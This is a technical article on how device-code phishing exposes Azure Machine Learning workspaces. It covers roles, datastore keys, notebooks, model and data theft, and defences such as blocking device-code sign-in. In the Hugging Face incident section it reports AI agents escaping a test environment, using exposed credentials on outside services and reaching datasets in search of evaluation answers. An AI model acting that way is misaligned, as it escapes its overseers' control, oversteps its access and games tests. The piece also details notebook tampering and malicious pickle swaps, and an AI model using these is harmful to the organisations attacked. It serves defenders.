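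The alternative is identity-based access, in which the datastore saves no secret. According to Microsoft, the storage account then checks the engineer's own identity when she browses data or works in a notebook under her own sign-in, and checks a managed identity when a job runs under one. The engineer needs her own storage roles, so a thief with her refresh token can still read her data. But the thief needs a token for Azure Storage and loses access when the tokens stop working, and the storage logs record the access under her name.

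Microsoft now documents Entra roles for a workspace's shared folders, which hold its notebooks. Older advice may suggest that this isn't possible. *Uncovering Azures Silent Threats* (Surana, 2023) noted that these folders accepted only an account name and key.

### What the AzureML Data Scientist role allows

Microsoft offers a role for machine-learning engineers called AzureML Data Scientist. Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for AI + machine learning* summarises it as allowing every action inside a workspace except creating or deleting compute and changing the workspace itself. Microsoft's edition for Azure in China had the same definition in August 2026. The full definition grants permission to read, write, delete and perform actions on anything within the workspace, except for ten operations.

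| Part of the workspace | What the role allows | What the role denies |
|---|---|---|
| The workspace itself | Using what is inside it | Creating, changing or deleting a workspace; fetching all its keys in one request |
| Jobs, models, data assets and endpoints | Reading, creating, changing and deleting them | Nothing |
| Datastores | Reading, creating, changing and deleting them; fetching their saved secrets | Nothing |
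| Compute | Seeing machines and running jobs on them | Creating, changing or deleting machines; fetching their secrets |
| Hubs and feature stores, which several projects can share | Reading them | Creating, changing or deleting them |
| Files in storage | Nothing directly, because the role has no data permissions | Nothing further |

The role's definition doesn't mention datastores, so the access in the datastore row is easy to miss. The broad permission to perform actions covers fetching a datastore's secrets, and none of the ten exceptions excludes that action. Microsoft confirms this by listing the role, along with Contributor and Azure AI Developer, among those that can retrieve datastore credentials.

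The role denies the request that returns the workspace's keys, including its storage key, but allows a request for the default datastore's secrets, which can hold the same storage key. It also appears to allow getting storage account keys from interactive notebooks, because Microsoft lists a separate permission for this and the role's wording covers it. Consistent with this, NetSPI found in testing that anyone with write permission on a workspace could still obtain the saved keys and credentials.

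Many organisations write their own version of the role, often starting from a sample. Microsoft's sample data scientist role denies access to workspace and compute keys but, like the built-in role, allows access to datastore secrets. Someone reviewing a custom role should look for the datastore permission by name, since blocking other keys can make the role seem stricter than it is.

#### Combining roles

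An exception in one Azure role doesn't override a permission in another. Microsoft suggests giving an engineer both the Data Scientist and Compute Operator roles if she needs to create her own machines. The Compute Operator role covers every operation on compute, including fetching the machines' secrets, which the Data Scientist role excludes. An engineer with both roles can therefore fetch those secrets.

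Engineers need a separate role to use a registry shared between workspaces. According to Microsoft, the AzureML Registry User role lets an engineer read, write and delete everything stored in the registry. Someone who steals a token from an engineer with this role could delete a model that other teams use.

#### The Reader role

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether someone with the read-only Reader role can see a workspace's saved credentials. Microsoft says in both its guide to workspace roles and its explanation of datastores that Readers can view datastore credentials, but Reader is missing from the list of built-in roles with the necessary permission.

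NetSPI's findings probably explain the difference. Aled Mehta and Christian Philipov had shown at a security conference that Readers could obtain these secrets. When NetSPI looked into it, Microsoft seemed to have closed that route, but Readers could still get the key to the storage account that held the notebooks. NetSPI reported this and Microsoft fixed it. The two pages that include Readers are therefore probably out of date, though a defender can check by trying to obtain the secrets with a test account that has only the Reader role.

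### Notebooks, jobs and the identities behind them

An attacker with a stolen token may gain access beyond what the engineer's own roles and the keys she can fetch allow. Code that runs in the workspace can contain other people's secrets, and it can run under an identity with more access than she has.

#### Secrets in notebooks

People often paste a password or an access key into a notebook while experimenting and forget to remove it. A notebook also saves its code's output, so a printed database password may remain in the file after someone deletes the line that printed it. Microsoft's *Authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other Azure services* recommends keeping such secrets in Key Vault instead of in Python code.

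These files are rarely private because, as NetSPI explains, a workspace keeps its notebooks in a shared folder in the storage account. NetSPI adds that Microsoft acknowledges people who share a workspace can change one another's code. A thief with one engineer's access may therefore find a colleague's password for a system the engineer has never used.

An attacker with write access to the folder can also add code to a colleague's notebook. The code runs when the colleague next uses the notebook, or at a set time if the notebook is scheduled. NetSPI showed that such code could obtain an access token for the person running it. The attacker could then reach the colleague's account too, even though the colleague never entered a device code.

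#### The identity of a job or machine

A managed identity has its own roles, and anyone who can run code under it can use them. Microsoft notes that a job may read data with the compute cluster's identity instead of that of the engineer who submitted it. An engineer who can't write to a storage account can still change the files there by submitting a job to a cluster that can.

Code running on a compute instance can also act as the person who created the instance. Orca Security, a cloud security company, tested this with a user who had access only to a workspace's storage account. Its researchers changed a script there to get code to run on a compute instance. The instance had single sign-on, which Azure enabled by default, so the code could get a token for the instance's creator. The creator owned the whole subscription, and the researchers used the token to make their test user an owner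 too.

Microsoft told Orca that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equal to access to the compute instance. Even so, it changed Azure Machine Learning to run scheduled jobs from a saved copy of their code, so editing the original script no longer affects them. This does not protect the notebooks that NetSPI edited, which people open and run from the shared folder. Microsoft also promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a later version.

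Orca believed that the machine's own identity had the Azure AI Administrator role, but Microsoft says the workspace's identity has that role. In workspaces created before 19 November 2024, the workspace's identity had an even broader role, Contributor on the entire resource group. Defenders can check each identity's roles in the Azure portal, since a workspace, its clusters and its compute instances can all have different identities.

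#### Trend Micro's findings and what Microsoft fixed

Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found that compute instances stored and logged credentials in plain text, as Surana recounts in *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service*. Hawkins and Thompson identify this flaw as CVE-2023-23382, for which Microsoft issued a fix in February 2023.

Surana and Fiser later discovered that each compute instance held a certificate and private key that also worked from outside Azure. A thief who copied both could fetch the workspace's storage key and tokens for the instance's managed identity. If an administrator replaced the storage key, the thief could fetch the new one. The certificate was valid for two years, and the researchers found no way to cancel it except by deleting the instance. The sign-in logs didn't help identify the theft, because a thief's activity looked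 almost the same as legitimate use and the entries contained no IP address.

Trend Micro reported the problem in April 2023. Microsoft rated it low in severity but later confirmed that it had fixed the problem as of January 2024, and the certificate no longer works outside the instance. Code running on the instance can still obtain the identity's tokens, because managed identities are designed to provide them.

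Similar flaws may appear again. AVID (2026), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a later one, CVE-2025-30390, which let an authorised user of Azure Machine Learning compute gain higher privileges. Defenders can't predict such flaws, but they can avoid giving a shared machine an identity whose misuse would do serious damage.

### One engineer's reach, worked through

Suppose Marta trains speech-recognition models at a small company. She has the AzureML Data Scientist role on one workspace, through a security group, and no role on the resource group. The workspace uses a saved key to access its default storage account. Customers' recordings are in a second storage account, which the workspace accesses through an identity-based datastore. Marta has the Storage Blob Data Reader role on that account. Neither storage account restricts access by network.

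An attacker phishes Marta with a device code and gets a refresh token that they can exchange for tokens to Resource Manager, Azure Machine Learning and Azure Storage. They can then do the following in her name:

| Resource | List | Read | Change | Permission that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the model registry | Yes | Yes, including where the model files are | Yes, including adding versions and deleting models | The Data Scientist role's permissions to read, write and delete |
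| Files in the default storage account | Yes, with the saved key | Yes, with the saved key | Yes, with the saved key | The Data Scientist role's permission to fetch datastore secrets |
| Customers' recordings | Yes | Yes | No | Storage Blob Data Reader |
| Compute cluster | Yes | Its settings, but not its secrets | They can run jobs on it but can't resize or delete it | The Data Scientist role, less its exceptions for compute |
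| Secrets in the workspace's key vault | No | No | No | None, because Marta has no role on the vault |

Marta has no storage role on the default account, so a review of that account's role assignments wouldn't show her name. The attacker can still open every file in the account, including the weights of the models listed in the registry. After the company revokes Marta's tokens and the remaining access tokens expire, the attacker loses access to the registry, the recordings and the cluster, but the key to the default account still works.

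The table covers only direct requests, and submitting a job could change two of its answers. If the cluster's identity can write to the recordings, because training jobs save cleaned-up copies there, the attacker can submit a job that alters them. The attacker may also be able to read from the vault even though Marta has no role on it, since Orca Security got a job to print a secret from the workspace's own vault. To complete the table, a defender has to look up the cluster's roles and treat them as if Marta held them too.

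The attacker could do more if an administrator had also made Marta a Contributor on the resource group. If the recordings' storage account was in that group and still accepted keys, the attacker could fetch the account's key and use it to read and change the recordings, even after Marta's tokens had expired. Her Storage Blob Data Reader role would still appear unchanged in the access list.

### How AWS and Google Cloud differ

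#### AWS

IAM Identity Center, Amazon's service for signing employees in to an organisation's AWS accounts, supports device code sign-in. Amazon's command-line program used this flow for all Identity Center sign-ins until version 2.22, released in late 2024. It now uses an ordinary browser sign-in by default and keeps device codes as an option for machines without a browser. The new default makes device codes less familiar to engineers, but an attacker can still start the older flow.

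The stolen token can't open SageMaker or any stored data directly. The attacker first has to exchange it at Identity Center, which lists the AWS accounts the engineer can use and her permission sets in each one. A permission set is a bundle of permissions, much like an Azure role. The attacker picks an account and a permission set, and gets temporary credentials with those permissions in that account.

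Those credentials last for an hour by default, and administrators can extend this to 12 hours. They work at every AWS service that the permission set allows, so the same credentials may open both SageMaker and S3, Amazon's file storage. A defender on AWS therefore needs to list all of the engineer's accounts and permission sets, including unused test accounts.

SageMaker generally keeps training data and model artefacts in S3, which checks the permissions of whoever makes the request. Notebooks and training jobs run under an identity called the execution role. If the engineer is allowed to start jobs with a powerful execution role, the attacker can indirectly use that role's access too. SageMaker has no close equivalent of Azure's default datastore, which has a saved key that opens the whole storage account. The nearest thing to that key is a long-lived AWS access key.

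#### Google Cloud

Google allows device code sign-in for only a short list of permissions, mainly basic profile details and limited access to Drive and YouTube. Access to Google Cloud isn't on the list, so an attacker can't use this method to get a token for Vertex AI. To sign in to Google's command-line program on a machine without a browser, an engineer completes the sign-in on another computer and copies the result back. An attacker could try to talk her into handing over that result, but she would have to send it to them, whereas a device code victim only types in a code she has received.

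Attackers can steal Google Cloud tokens in other ways. In the Vertex AI attack that Hawkins and Thompson outline, a user runs malware from a phishing message. The attacker gains higher privileges on the company's network, moves to a machine-learning engineer's workstation and takes the access tokens that Google's command-line program has stored there.

Such a token normally covers all of Google Cloud, so the engineer's roles determine what it can reach. Administrators can grant roles on an organisation, a folder, a project or a single resource, and a grant also applies to everything below that level, as on Azure. Vertex AI and Cloud Storage have separate roles. The attack that Hawkins and Thompson describe uses both services, with the attacker exporting the model to a storage location that the engineer can use and collecting it there. Notebooks and training jobs run as service accounts, Google's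 version of managed identities, so a defender has to check the roles of those accounts as well as the engineer's.

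## How datasets and models are taken, and what the thief gains

An attacker whose token grants access to a workspace can copy its models with the same kinds of requests that the engineers' tools routinely send. Hawkins and Thompson demonstrated this in January 2025 on Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML, a smaller commercial platform. They started with a valid credential and used each platform's normal functions, so the providers had no flaw to patch.

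### From a phished data scientist to exported models

In the Azure scenario, the attacker phishes a data scientist with a device code and obtains an access token. The attacker presents the token to the Azure Machine Learning REST API, the web interface that programs use to control the service, and can then export any model the data scientist can open.

In the BigML scenario, an attacker finds an API key, which works like a password for programs, in code that somebody has published on GitHub, and uses it to download private datasets without having to deceive anyone. BigML's keys don't expire, so a key left in an old project may still work. The Vertex AI scenario described earlier takes far more effort, because the attacker has to break into an engineer's workstation to steal a token. With device code phishing, the attacker never runs anything on the victim's computers, so anti-malware software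 there has nothing to detect.

Whatever the credential, the attacker checks it, lists the workspaces, datasets and models it opens, and then downloads the chosen files. The steps before the download return only short lists, so a defender who watches for large downloads will notice the theft only once the files are leaving. The attacker can also learn a good deal from the lists, because engineers name their models so that colleagues can find the right one.

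Hawkins and Thompson released a free tool that automates these stages so that security teams could rehearse the attack and write alerts for it, but criminals can download it too. By June 2025 it supported five platforms and could also tamper with models, according to Hawkins. An attacker therefore needs little knowledge of machine learning to steal model files with a working token.

### Theft with read-only access

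In the 2025 follow-up study, Hawkins added thefts from Amazon SageMaker and from MLflow, which can run as a separate server with its own model registry.

In the MLflow theft, the attacker takes a data scientist's Azure Machine Learning credentials from a workstation, opens a notebook in the Azure workspace and finds the username and password for the MLflow server written in it. With that login, the attacker can list the server's models and download one. An attacker who used a phished token to open the same notebook would find the same password. Like a saved storage key, that password would still work after the company revoked the token.

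For SageMaker, where the attacker starts with leaked AWS keys, Hawkins gives the least access that each attack needs, in terms of Amazon's ready-made sets of permissions:

| Attack | Access to SageMaker | Access to S3 file storage |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a model from the registry | Read-only | Read-only |
| Replace a model's files | Read-only | Full |
| Run code on a notebook machine by changing its start-up script | Full | None listed |

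The first row should worry administrators most, because read-only access is enough to steal a model. It stops someone from deleting or altering the model, but administrators often treat it as the safe choice and give it to new staff, contractors and reporting tools without much thought.

The second row shows that permission to change a model can come from outside the machine-learning service. An account with read-only access to SageMaker's registry can still replace a registered model if it can write to the underlying storage. Hawkins doesn't give a similar minimum for MLflow or Azure, but on Azure the roles and saved datastore keys described earlier can give an ordinary data scientist both kinds of access.

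### Replacing a model with one that runs code

Hawkins's Azure scenario starts like the theft, but this time the attacker also puts something back.

The model in the scenario includes a file in the pickle format, which Python programs use to save objects. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and Python runs those instructions when it loads the file. The attacker adds a malicious instruction to the downloaded file, then uploads it to the datastore, replacing the original. The instruction doesn't run until somebody deploys the model. The machine that loads the model then opens a connection to the attacker, who can run commands on that machine.

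The registry shows little sign of the tampering. An engineer who registers a changed model gets a new version number, but Hawkins's method reads the registry entry and changes only the stored file, so the name and version stay the same. A team would notice the change if it compared the file's checksum (a short value calculated from its contents) with one recorded at registration, provided the attacker couldn't change the recorded value as well.

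In the demonstration, the malicious file replaces the real model, so the deployed service would presumably stop giving useful predictions and somebody would investigate. Hawkins notes that an attacker could instead add the malicious code to the existing model. This would be harder to notice because the model could keep working.

According to Hawkins, an attacker who controls the deployment machine, rather than just a copy of the model, can read what customers send to the model and what it returns, use the computing power for free, or look for credentials to other Azure resources. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a related danger on Vertex AI, where a poisoned model that a team deploys from a public repository can send out the team's other models. Hawkins and Thompson mention a real attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging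 Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, contained code that opened a connection to the attacker.

Models saved in some formats, such as safetensors, aren't open to this because the file stores only the weights and a description of them, so loading it doesn't run any code. An attacker with write access could still change the weights to make the model worse. They could also alter the training data before the next training run, which Hawkins and Thompson call data poisoning.

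### How far the demonstrations go

The IBM studies show that an attacker needs only a token from device code phishing, and no malware or software flaw, to steal or replace a model in Azure Machine Learning if the victim has suitable permissions. Hawkins adds that the team has carried out the second study's scenarios in authorised tests for clients, so the attacks worked on real organisations' systems as well as in a laboratory.

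It is harder to say how often these attacks would work, because Hawkins doesn't report how many clients the team tested, how many attempts failed or how soon the clients' defenders noticed. A red team also has advantages that criminals lack, such as permission to keep trying. The published scenarios don't include a comparison between well-protected and poorly protected workspaces, so defenders can't use them to judge how much any single setting would have helped.

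The studies are also easy to overstate, because any service has to let in people with valid credentials. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) cites IBM's research as showing that the three platforms "are vulnerable to attacks by adversaries with valid credentials", which is true, but also true of email and payroll systems. Defenders need to know how much one credential gives access to, and the SageMaker permissions in Hawkins's second study are more informative about that than the fact that the attacks succeeded.

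### Copying a model and imitating it

Researchers use "model extraction" for two attacks, and the defences against one do little against the other. Hawkins and Thompson use the term for downloading a model's files with stolen credentials. They contrast this with an earlier academic paper on BigML, in which the attacker could only query a published model for predictions.

An attacker can imitate a model by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a new model to give similar ones. The new model may behave much like the original on the kinds of input the attacker tried, but it has different weights and can go wrong on untested inputs. Patel and colleagues cite as an example the well-known allegation that DeepSeek's V3 model resulted from repeated, unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models. If this is true, DeepSeek reproduced some of those models' behaviour without obtaining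 their weights.

A thief who downloads a model's files gets an exact copy. This requires access to the storage, while someone who imitates the model by training another on its answers may need only a customer account. Limiting how many questions each customer can ask slows imitation, and locking down the storage account protects against downloads, but neither measure affects the other attack. A phished engineer's token may allow both, though a thief who can download the original has little reason to spend weeks imitating it.

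### How long the copying takes

The time needed to copy the files depends on their size and the speed of the connection. A model's size is roughly its number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) multiplied by the space each one takes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries an eighth of a gigabyte each second, so copying the model takes 14 × 8 = 112 seconds.

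| What the attacker copies | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One company's archive of code, models and datasets | 240 GB | 5.3 hours | 32 minutes | 3 minutes |
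| Large training dataset | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, found the archive within reach of a server that attackers had compromised. They describe it as everything the company had been doing for the past few years.

These figures are for a connection that runs at full speed throughout. Storage limits and a distant server would slow the copying, while an attacker who rents a machine in the same cloud region might get a faster connection than a home one. Many models that businesses use are much smaller than these. A 50 MB fraud-detection model would take less than half a second to copy at 1 gigabit per second.

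An access token lasts about an hour, long enough to copy 450 GB at 1 gigabit per second. The thief could copy both models and the archive well within that hour, but the terabyte dataset would take longer and require new access tokens or a saved storage key. A security team that reviews its alerts the next morning will therefore usually be too late to stop the theft.

### What the weights give a thief

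An organisation can revoke a stolen token, but the thief keeps any model they have already downloaded. They can run the weights on their own machines for as long as they like, and the owner's logs won't record that use.

The most obvious gain is that the thief avoids the cost of training a model. They can use the stolen one to sell a competing service or train it further for another purpose. Hawkins and Thompson give the example of a model that predicts commodity prices, which a thief could use to guide trades. The thief would probably also need the model's input data, such as the same price feeds, prepared in the same way.

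Stealing a model that protects a system mainly lets the thief practise evading it. Someone with a copy of a bank's fraud-detection model can test thousands of invented transactions on it and submit only those that pass to the bank. Failed attempts on the live system might have raised an alarm. Hawkins lists this use along with reading a company's business logic out of the model, finding passwords left in its files, and passing on an altered copy with hidden behaviour.

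Small files can be valuable too. Many organisations start with a public language model and train an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights that adjusts the model to their own work. The public model is free, so the adapter holds most of what the organisation paid for. Unit 42 warns that a thief can use a stolen adapter to reproduce the tuning, and that the adapter may expose sensitive information from its training data. A defender who sets an alert for downloads above 10 GB could miss this theft.

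A thief also needs the hardware to run a stolen model. Running the 140 GB model at full precision generally takes several data-centre graphics processors. A rival company can easily rent these, but a small-time fraudster may not bother.

### What the training data gives a thief

A criminal can make money from stolen training data without special hardware or any knowledge of machine learning. If the data contains personal or health records, the criminal can sell them, use them for fraud or threaten to publish them unless the owner pays. For many attackers, the dataset is therefore probably worth more than the model trained on it.

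A dataset may contain sensitive material by accident. Hawkins and Thompson note that the data behind a coding assistant can contain credentials, because programmers leave passwords and keys in their code. A thief can search for these and use any that still work, so one stolen dataset may give access to systems unrelated to machine learning. Hawkins and Thompson also warn about the documents used in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up information to answer questions. These may include an organisation's contracts, support tickets and internal reports. A thief who reaches the collection can read the documents directly instead of having to extract their contents through a chatbot.

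A competitor may want the data to train its own model, since collecting and labelling examples can take years. That model can have a different design from the victim's and would contain no copied weights, so the victim might find it difficult to prove the theft.

Someone who takes both the model and the data can retrain the model when it goes out of date and check which records it reproduces most readily. The workspace's history of training runs, with its scripts and measurements, shows them how the team trained the model and which approaches failed. If they still have write access, they can test poisoned data on their own copy and change the original only once they know the effect is hard to notice.

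### Real incidents of 2025 and 2026

#### Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder used stolen cloud and cluster credentials to reach a limited set of the company's internal datasets in July 2026. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder collected the credentials there and used them to move through several internal clusters over a weekend.

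Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later identified the intruders as its own AI agents, which had escaped from a closed test environment and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. On the way, they used exposed login credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* adds that the agents reached five datasets that seemed to contain cybersecurity challenges and solutions. They also tried to connect to Hugging Face's main production database, but network restrictions blocked them. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had affected unrelated customers' models or datasets.

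The theft didn't start with device code phishing, but its later part resembles the IBM scenarios because the intruder used valid credentials to read data. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week, which is a sensible target given the copying times above.

#### Mercor

The breach at Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to AI companies, involved far more data. Alger (2026) traces it to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. TeamPCP, a hacking group, had inserted malicious code that harvested credentials from companies using the library. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

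A second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken more than 4 TB from Mercor. Citing court filings and the hackers' claims, The Next Web (2026) breaks this down into 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about 3 TB of interview recordings and identity documents. The data may include the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor had not confirmed the hackers' figure. It states as fact only that the LiteLLM attack hit Mercor, that the company contained it and that at least one major client paused its work.

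That client was Meta. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had leaked. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) lists AI training information among the exposed material. A breach at a supplier can expose an AI company's training data even if the attacker never enters the company's own workspace.

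Tom's Hardware reports that outsiders later used information stolen in the Mercor breach to access Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected users. They were able to use the model, which is different from taking its weights.

#### Models within reach

In other cases, outsiders could have taken models, but nobody has shown that they did. For its *Exposure Report*, Wiz examined the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading private AI firms that had a presence on GitHub, and found that 65% of them had leaked working secrets there. One company's leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models, and keys belonging to its employees exposed the training data of many more. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies didn't reach them or got no reply.

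Lumelsky and Elbaz describe attacks that didn't require a token. In November 2025, attackers were taking over clusters that ran Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across many machines. They could get in because the owners had left the clusters open to the internet without a login. Some of the machines held proprietary models, which the attackers could have copied. The researchers report that the attackers took database credentials but mainly used the victims' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

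#### Using models at the victim's expense

Other criminals run models on the victim's account instead of stealing files, which the security industry calls LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the credentials needed to do this. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that fraudulent charges at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases.

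An intruder may both copy data and use the victim's cloud computing. SecuriTricks' *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026) briefly describes an attack in which someone found AWS credentials in public storage, copied data, ran models through Amazon's Bedrock service and started machines with graphics processors, possibly to train a model. It doesn't specify what data was copied. An unexpected bill for model use may therefore be the first sign of a stolen credential, and the security team should check the storage logs for downloads before treating it as a billing problem.

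## Turning off device code sign-in while engineers keep working

An organisation that uses Entra ID can refuse to issue tokens to anyone who signs in with a device code. If a phished engineer then typed in the attacker's code, entered her password and passed MFA, the attacker would still receive no token. Taiwo and Dubree (2026), in *The New Hotness in Phishing*, call this the single most effective control against the attack. They draw on break-ins that their security company, TrustedSec, has investigated.

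An administrator can set up the block in a few minutes, but finding the engineers who rely on device codes and giving them another way to sign in takes much longer.

### How the block works

Administrators can block device code sign-in with a Conditional Access policy. They choose which users and services the policy covers, select device code flow under the "authentication flows" condition, and set the policy to block access. Microsoft's *Block authentication flows with Conditional Access policy* recommends covering all users and all services. Each user needs at least an Entra ID P1 licence.

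Entra ID applies the policy when it decides whether to issue a token, so the engineer may get through most of the sign-in before it fails.

The policy also covers later use of tokens obtained with a device code. Microsoft calls this protocol tracking. Entra ID marks a session that began with a device code and keeps the mark each time the client refreshes its tokens. In Microsoft's example, an organisation blocks device codes everywhere except SharePoint. If a user signs in to SharePoint with a code and then tries to open Exchange mail in the same session, Entra ID blocks the attempt, even if the second sign-in doesn't use a code.

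Once device code sign-in is blocked, an attacker who has already phished an engineer should be unable to refresh the stolen tokens. The block doesn't affect storage keys the attacker has copied or access tokens already issued, so a security team that knows of a theft still has to revoke the tokens and replace the keys.

Protocol tracking can also block legitimate users. If an engineer signs in with a device code on Monday and the block begins on Tuesday, her tools may stop working even though she hasn't typed a code that day. Microsoft describes this as expected behaviour and recommends no fix. Signing in again through a browser should start a new session without the device code mark.

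### Microsoft's managed policy and its defaults in 2026

Some organisations already have the block because Microsoft created it for them. *New Microsoft-managed policies to raise your identity security posture* (Gupta, 2025) announced a policy for customers that had not used device code sign-in in the past 25 days. It would spend at least 45 days in report-only mode, in which Entra ID records what a policy would have done without enforcing it.

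The 25-day test avoided interrupting anyone's work, but it left out organisations whose engineers used device codes. A company with a machine-learning team was probably less likely to get the policy than one whose staff used only mail and documents.

In July 2025, Microsoft had no further deployments scheduled. Its current documentation doesn't repeat the 25-day test. Microsoft says it gives managed policies to eligible organisations, depending on their licences and features, and normally turns them on after at least 30 days unless an administrator has set them to "Off". It sends a warning two weeks beforehand.

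An administrator can check the Conditional Access list for a policy with "Microsoft" in the "Created by" column. They can turn a managed policy on or off and exclude users from it, but they have to copy it to change anything else.

Microsoft had not turned off device code sign-in for everyone by late 2026. Cloudaware notes in its audit instructions that no policy blocks it by default. Tenable's *5.2.2.12 (L1) Ensure the device code sign-in flow is blocked* still places the block at Level 1, the basic tier of its checks.

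Organisations on the free edition of Entra ID rely on security defaults, a set of basic protections that administrators have had to turn on or off together. *Microsoft Entra Security Defaults Adds Individual Controls For MFA And Authentication Protection* (Nair, 2026) reports that Microsoft is testing separate switches for four of these protections, including one that blocks device codes. In October 2026 the switches were in private preview, open only to organisations Microsoft had invited.

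### Finding and sorting the current uses

To find out who uses device codes, the administrator needs to search the sign-in logs by two fields. According to Microsoft, "Authentication protocol" identifies sign-ins made with a device code, and "Original transfer method" identifies later activity in a session that began with one.

Suppose an engineer signed in with a device code on a build server two months ago, and a nightly script has been refreshing her tokens ever since. Searching the past month by the second field finds the script's activity, but searching by the first field doesn't. Entra ID lists these background refreshes separately from sign-ins by a person, so the administrator has to check both lists.

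The logs cover only 30 days, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Block Device Code Authentication Requests with Conditional Access* (2024), so they may miss someone who rebuilds a server once a quarter. An organisation can export its logs to keep them longer, but waiting three months to block device code sign-in would be a mistake. It would leave everyone exposed to avoid inconveniencing one person, who can ask the help desk for another way to sign in.

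Microsoft advises identifying the user, application, service, location, device and business owner for each use of device code sign-in. The administrator will often need to ask the engineer why she used a code, because a log entry for the Azure CLI doesn't show whether she needed one or used it out of habit. If nobody can explain a sign-in, the security team should investigate it as possible phishing before anyone adds it to a list of legitimate uses.

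Microsoft recommends allowing device code sign-in only for well-documented and secured cases, such as old tools that the organisation can't update. By that standard, most engineering uses can be replaced.

### Replacements for each engineering need

#### Work on a laptop

An engineer with a working browser can use the ordinary OAuth sign-in, called the authorization code flow. Modern clients combine it with Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which works as follows:

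1. The client creates a random secret and sends the authorization server a hash of it, a value that the server can use to check the secret later but that doesn't reveal it.
2. The engineer signs in, and the server redirects her browser to an address on her own laptop with a one-time authorization code.
3. The client sends the server that code and the original secret. The server hashes the secret and issues tokens only if the result matches the hash it received at the start.

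With PKCE, someone who intercepts the authorization code can't use it without a secret created by the client that started the sign-in. PKCE doesn't protect an engineer who completes a sign-in that an attacker began, because the attacker's client created the secret. The redirect protects her by sending the code to her laptop rather than to the attacker. An attacker might still persuade some people to copy the web address containing the code and send it back.

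Most engineers can make this replacement easily because they need only an up-to-date command-line program and a browser it can open. Redmond (2026) reports in *Interactive Graph Sessions with Default App to use WAM* that Microsoft plans to make its Graph command-line tool sign users in through the Windows broker, as the Azure CLI already does.

#### Training machines in Azure

A training job that only reads data and saves results can use a managed identity instead of the engineer's own credentials. An administrator assigns this identity to the machine and grants it the roles the job needs. An attacker who phishes the engineer can't get the identity's tokens directly, but may still be able to submit a job that runs under it.

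Azure doesn't charge separately for managed identities, but working out which roles each machine needs takes time. A team may also need separate machines for confidential datasets, since everyone on a shared machine can use its identity. The storage logs will record the machine's identity instead of the engineer's, so an investigator will have to check the job history to see whose code was running.

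Some actions should still carry a person's name, such as approving a model for release. The engineer can do these from her laptop.

#### Pipelines

A pipeline automatically tests code, trains a model or deploys one, often after an engineer changes the code. If the pipeline runs on tokens from her device code sign-in, it has all her access and stops working when her session ends.

Workload identity federation lets the pipeline sign in under its own identity without a stored password. The service that runs the pipeline, such as GitHub Actions, issues a short-lived signed token that names the repository and often the branch. Entra ID checks those details against a rule an administrator has set and, if they match, returns an access token for the pipeline's identity.

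Creating and maintaining these rules may take half a day for each pipeline, including testing. A rule that trusts any branch in the repository would give an engineer's unfinished experiment the same access as the release process. Even with a rule that trusts only one branch, an attacker who steals access to an engineer's GitHub account might edit the pipeline on that branch to copy the models, so changes to the branch should need a second person's approval.

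#### Remote machines outside Azure

An engineer may have to sign in to Azure from a training server in her organisation's own building or in another company's cloud. She can do this by running a browser on the server through a remote desktop. The browser and the client are then on the same machine, so the redirect works. Some code editors can instead pass the redirect from the browser on the engineer's laptop to the server over their existing connection.

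Remote browsers are slow and need maintenance, and the engineer's tokens still end up on a machine that other people may administer. For regular work, submitting jobs from the laptop is usually better. Azure Arc, Microsoft's service for managing machines outside Azure, can also give a server its own managed identity.

### From report-only mode to enforcement

The administrator can create the policy in report-only mode on the first day, while still searching for existing uses. The policy should exclude the organisation's emergency access accounts, which let administrators back in if a mistake locks everyone out. Microsoft advises testing the policy with selected accounts, reviewing the results and then turning it on.

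The organisation should set the date for that last step in advance, because a report-only policy is easy to mistake for a working one. WinAdminHub relays a case from the security company Cyderes in which an intruder registered a device and obtained a primary refresh token. The victim had relevant policies but had left them in report-only mode, so they recorded what they would have done without blocking anything.

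Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* reports that around 25% of organisations that have paid for Conditional Access haven't set up any policies. Huntress gives no sample size, and the companies it sees may not be typical, but any organisation in this position could block device code sign-in without buying anything new.

A policy that appears to be on may still fail to block a sign-in. Lucas (2026), an administrator writing on Microsoft's support forum, found a successful device code sign-in almost a year after Microsoft had created a blocking policy for the organisation. A Microsoft moderator replied that Entra ID had apparently not enforced the policy on that sign-in. To check for this, an administrator can try a device code sign-in with an ordinary test account after turning the policy on and after each change to it.

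### Exceptions

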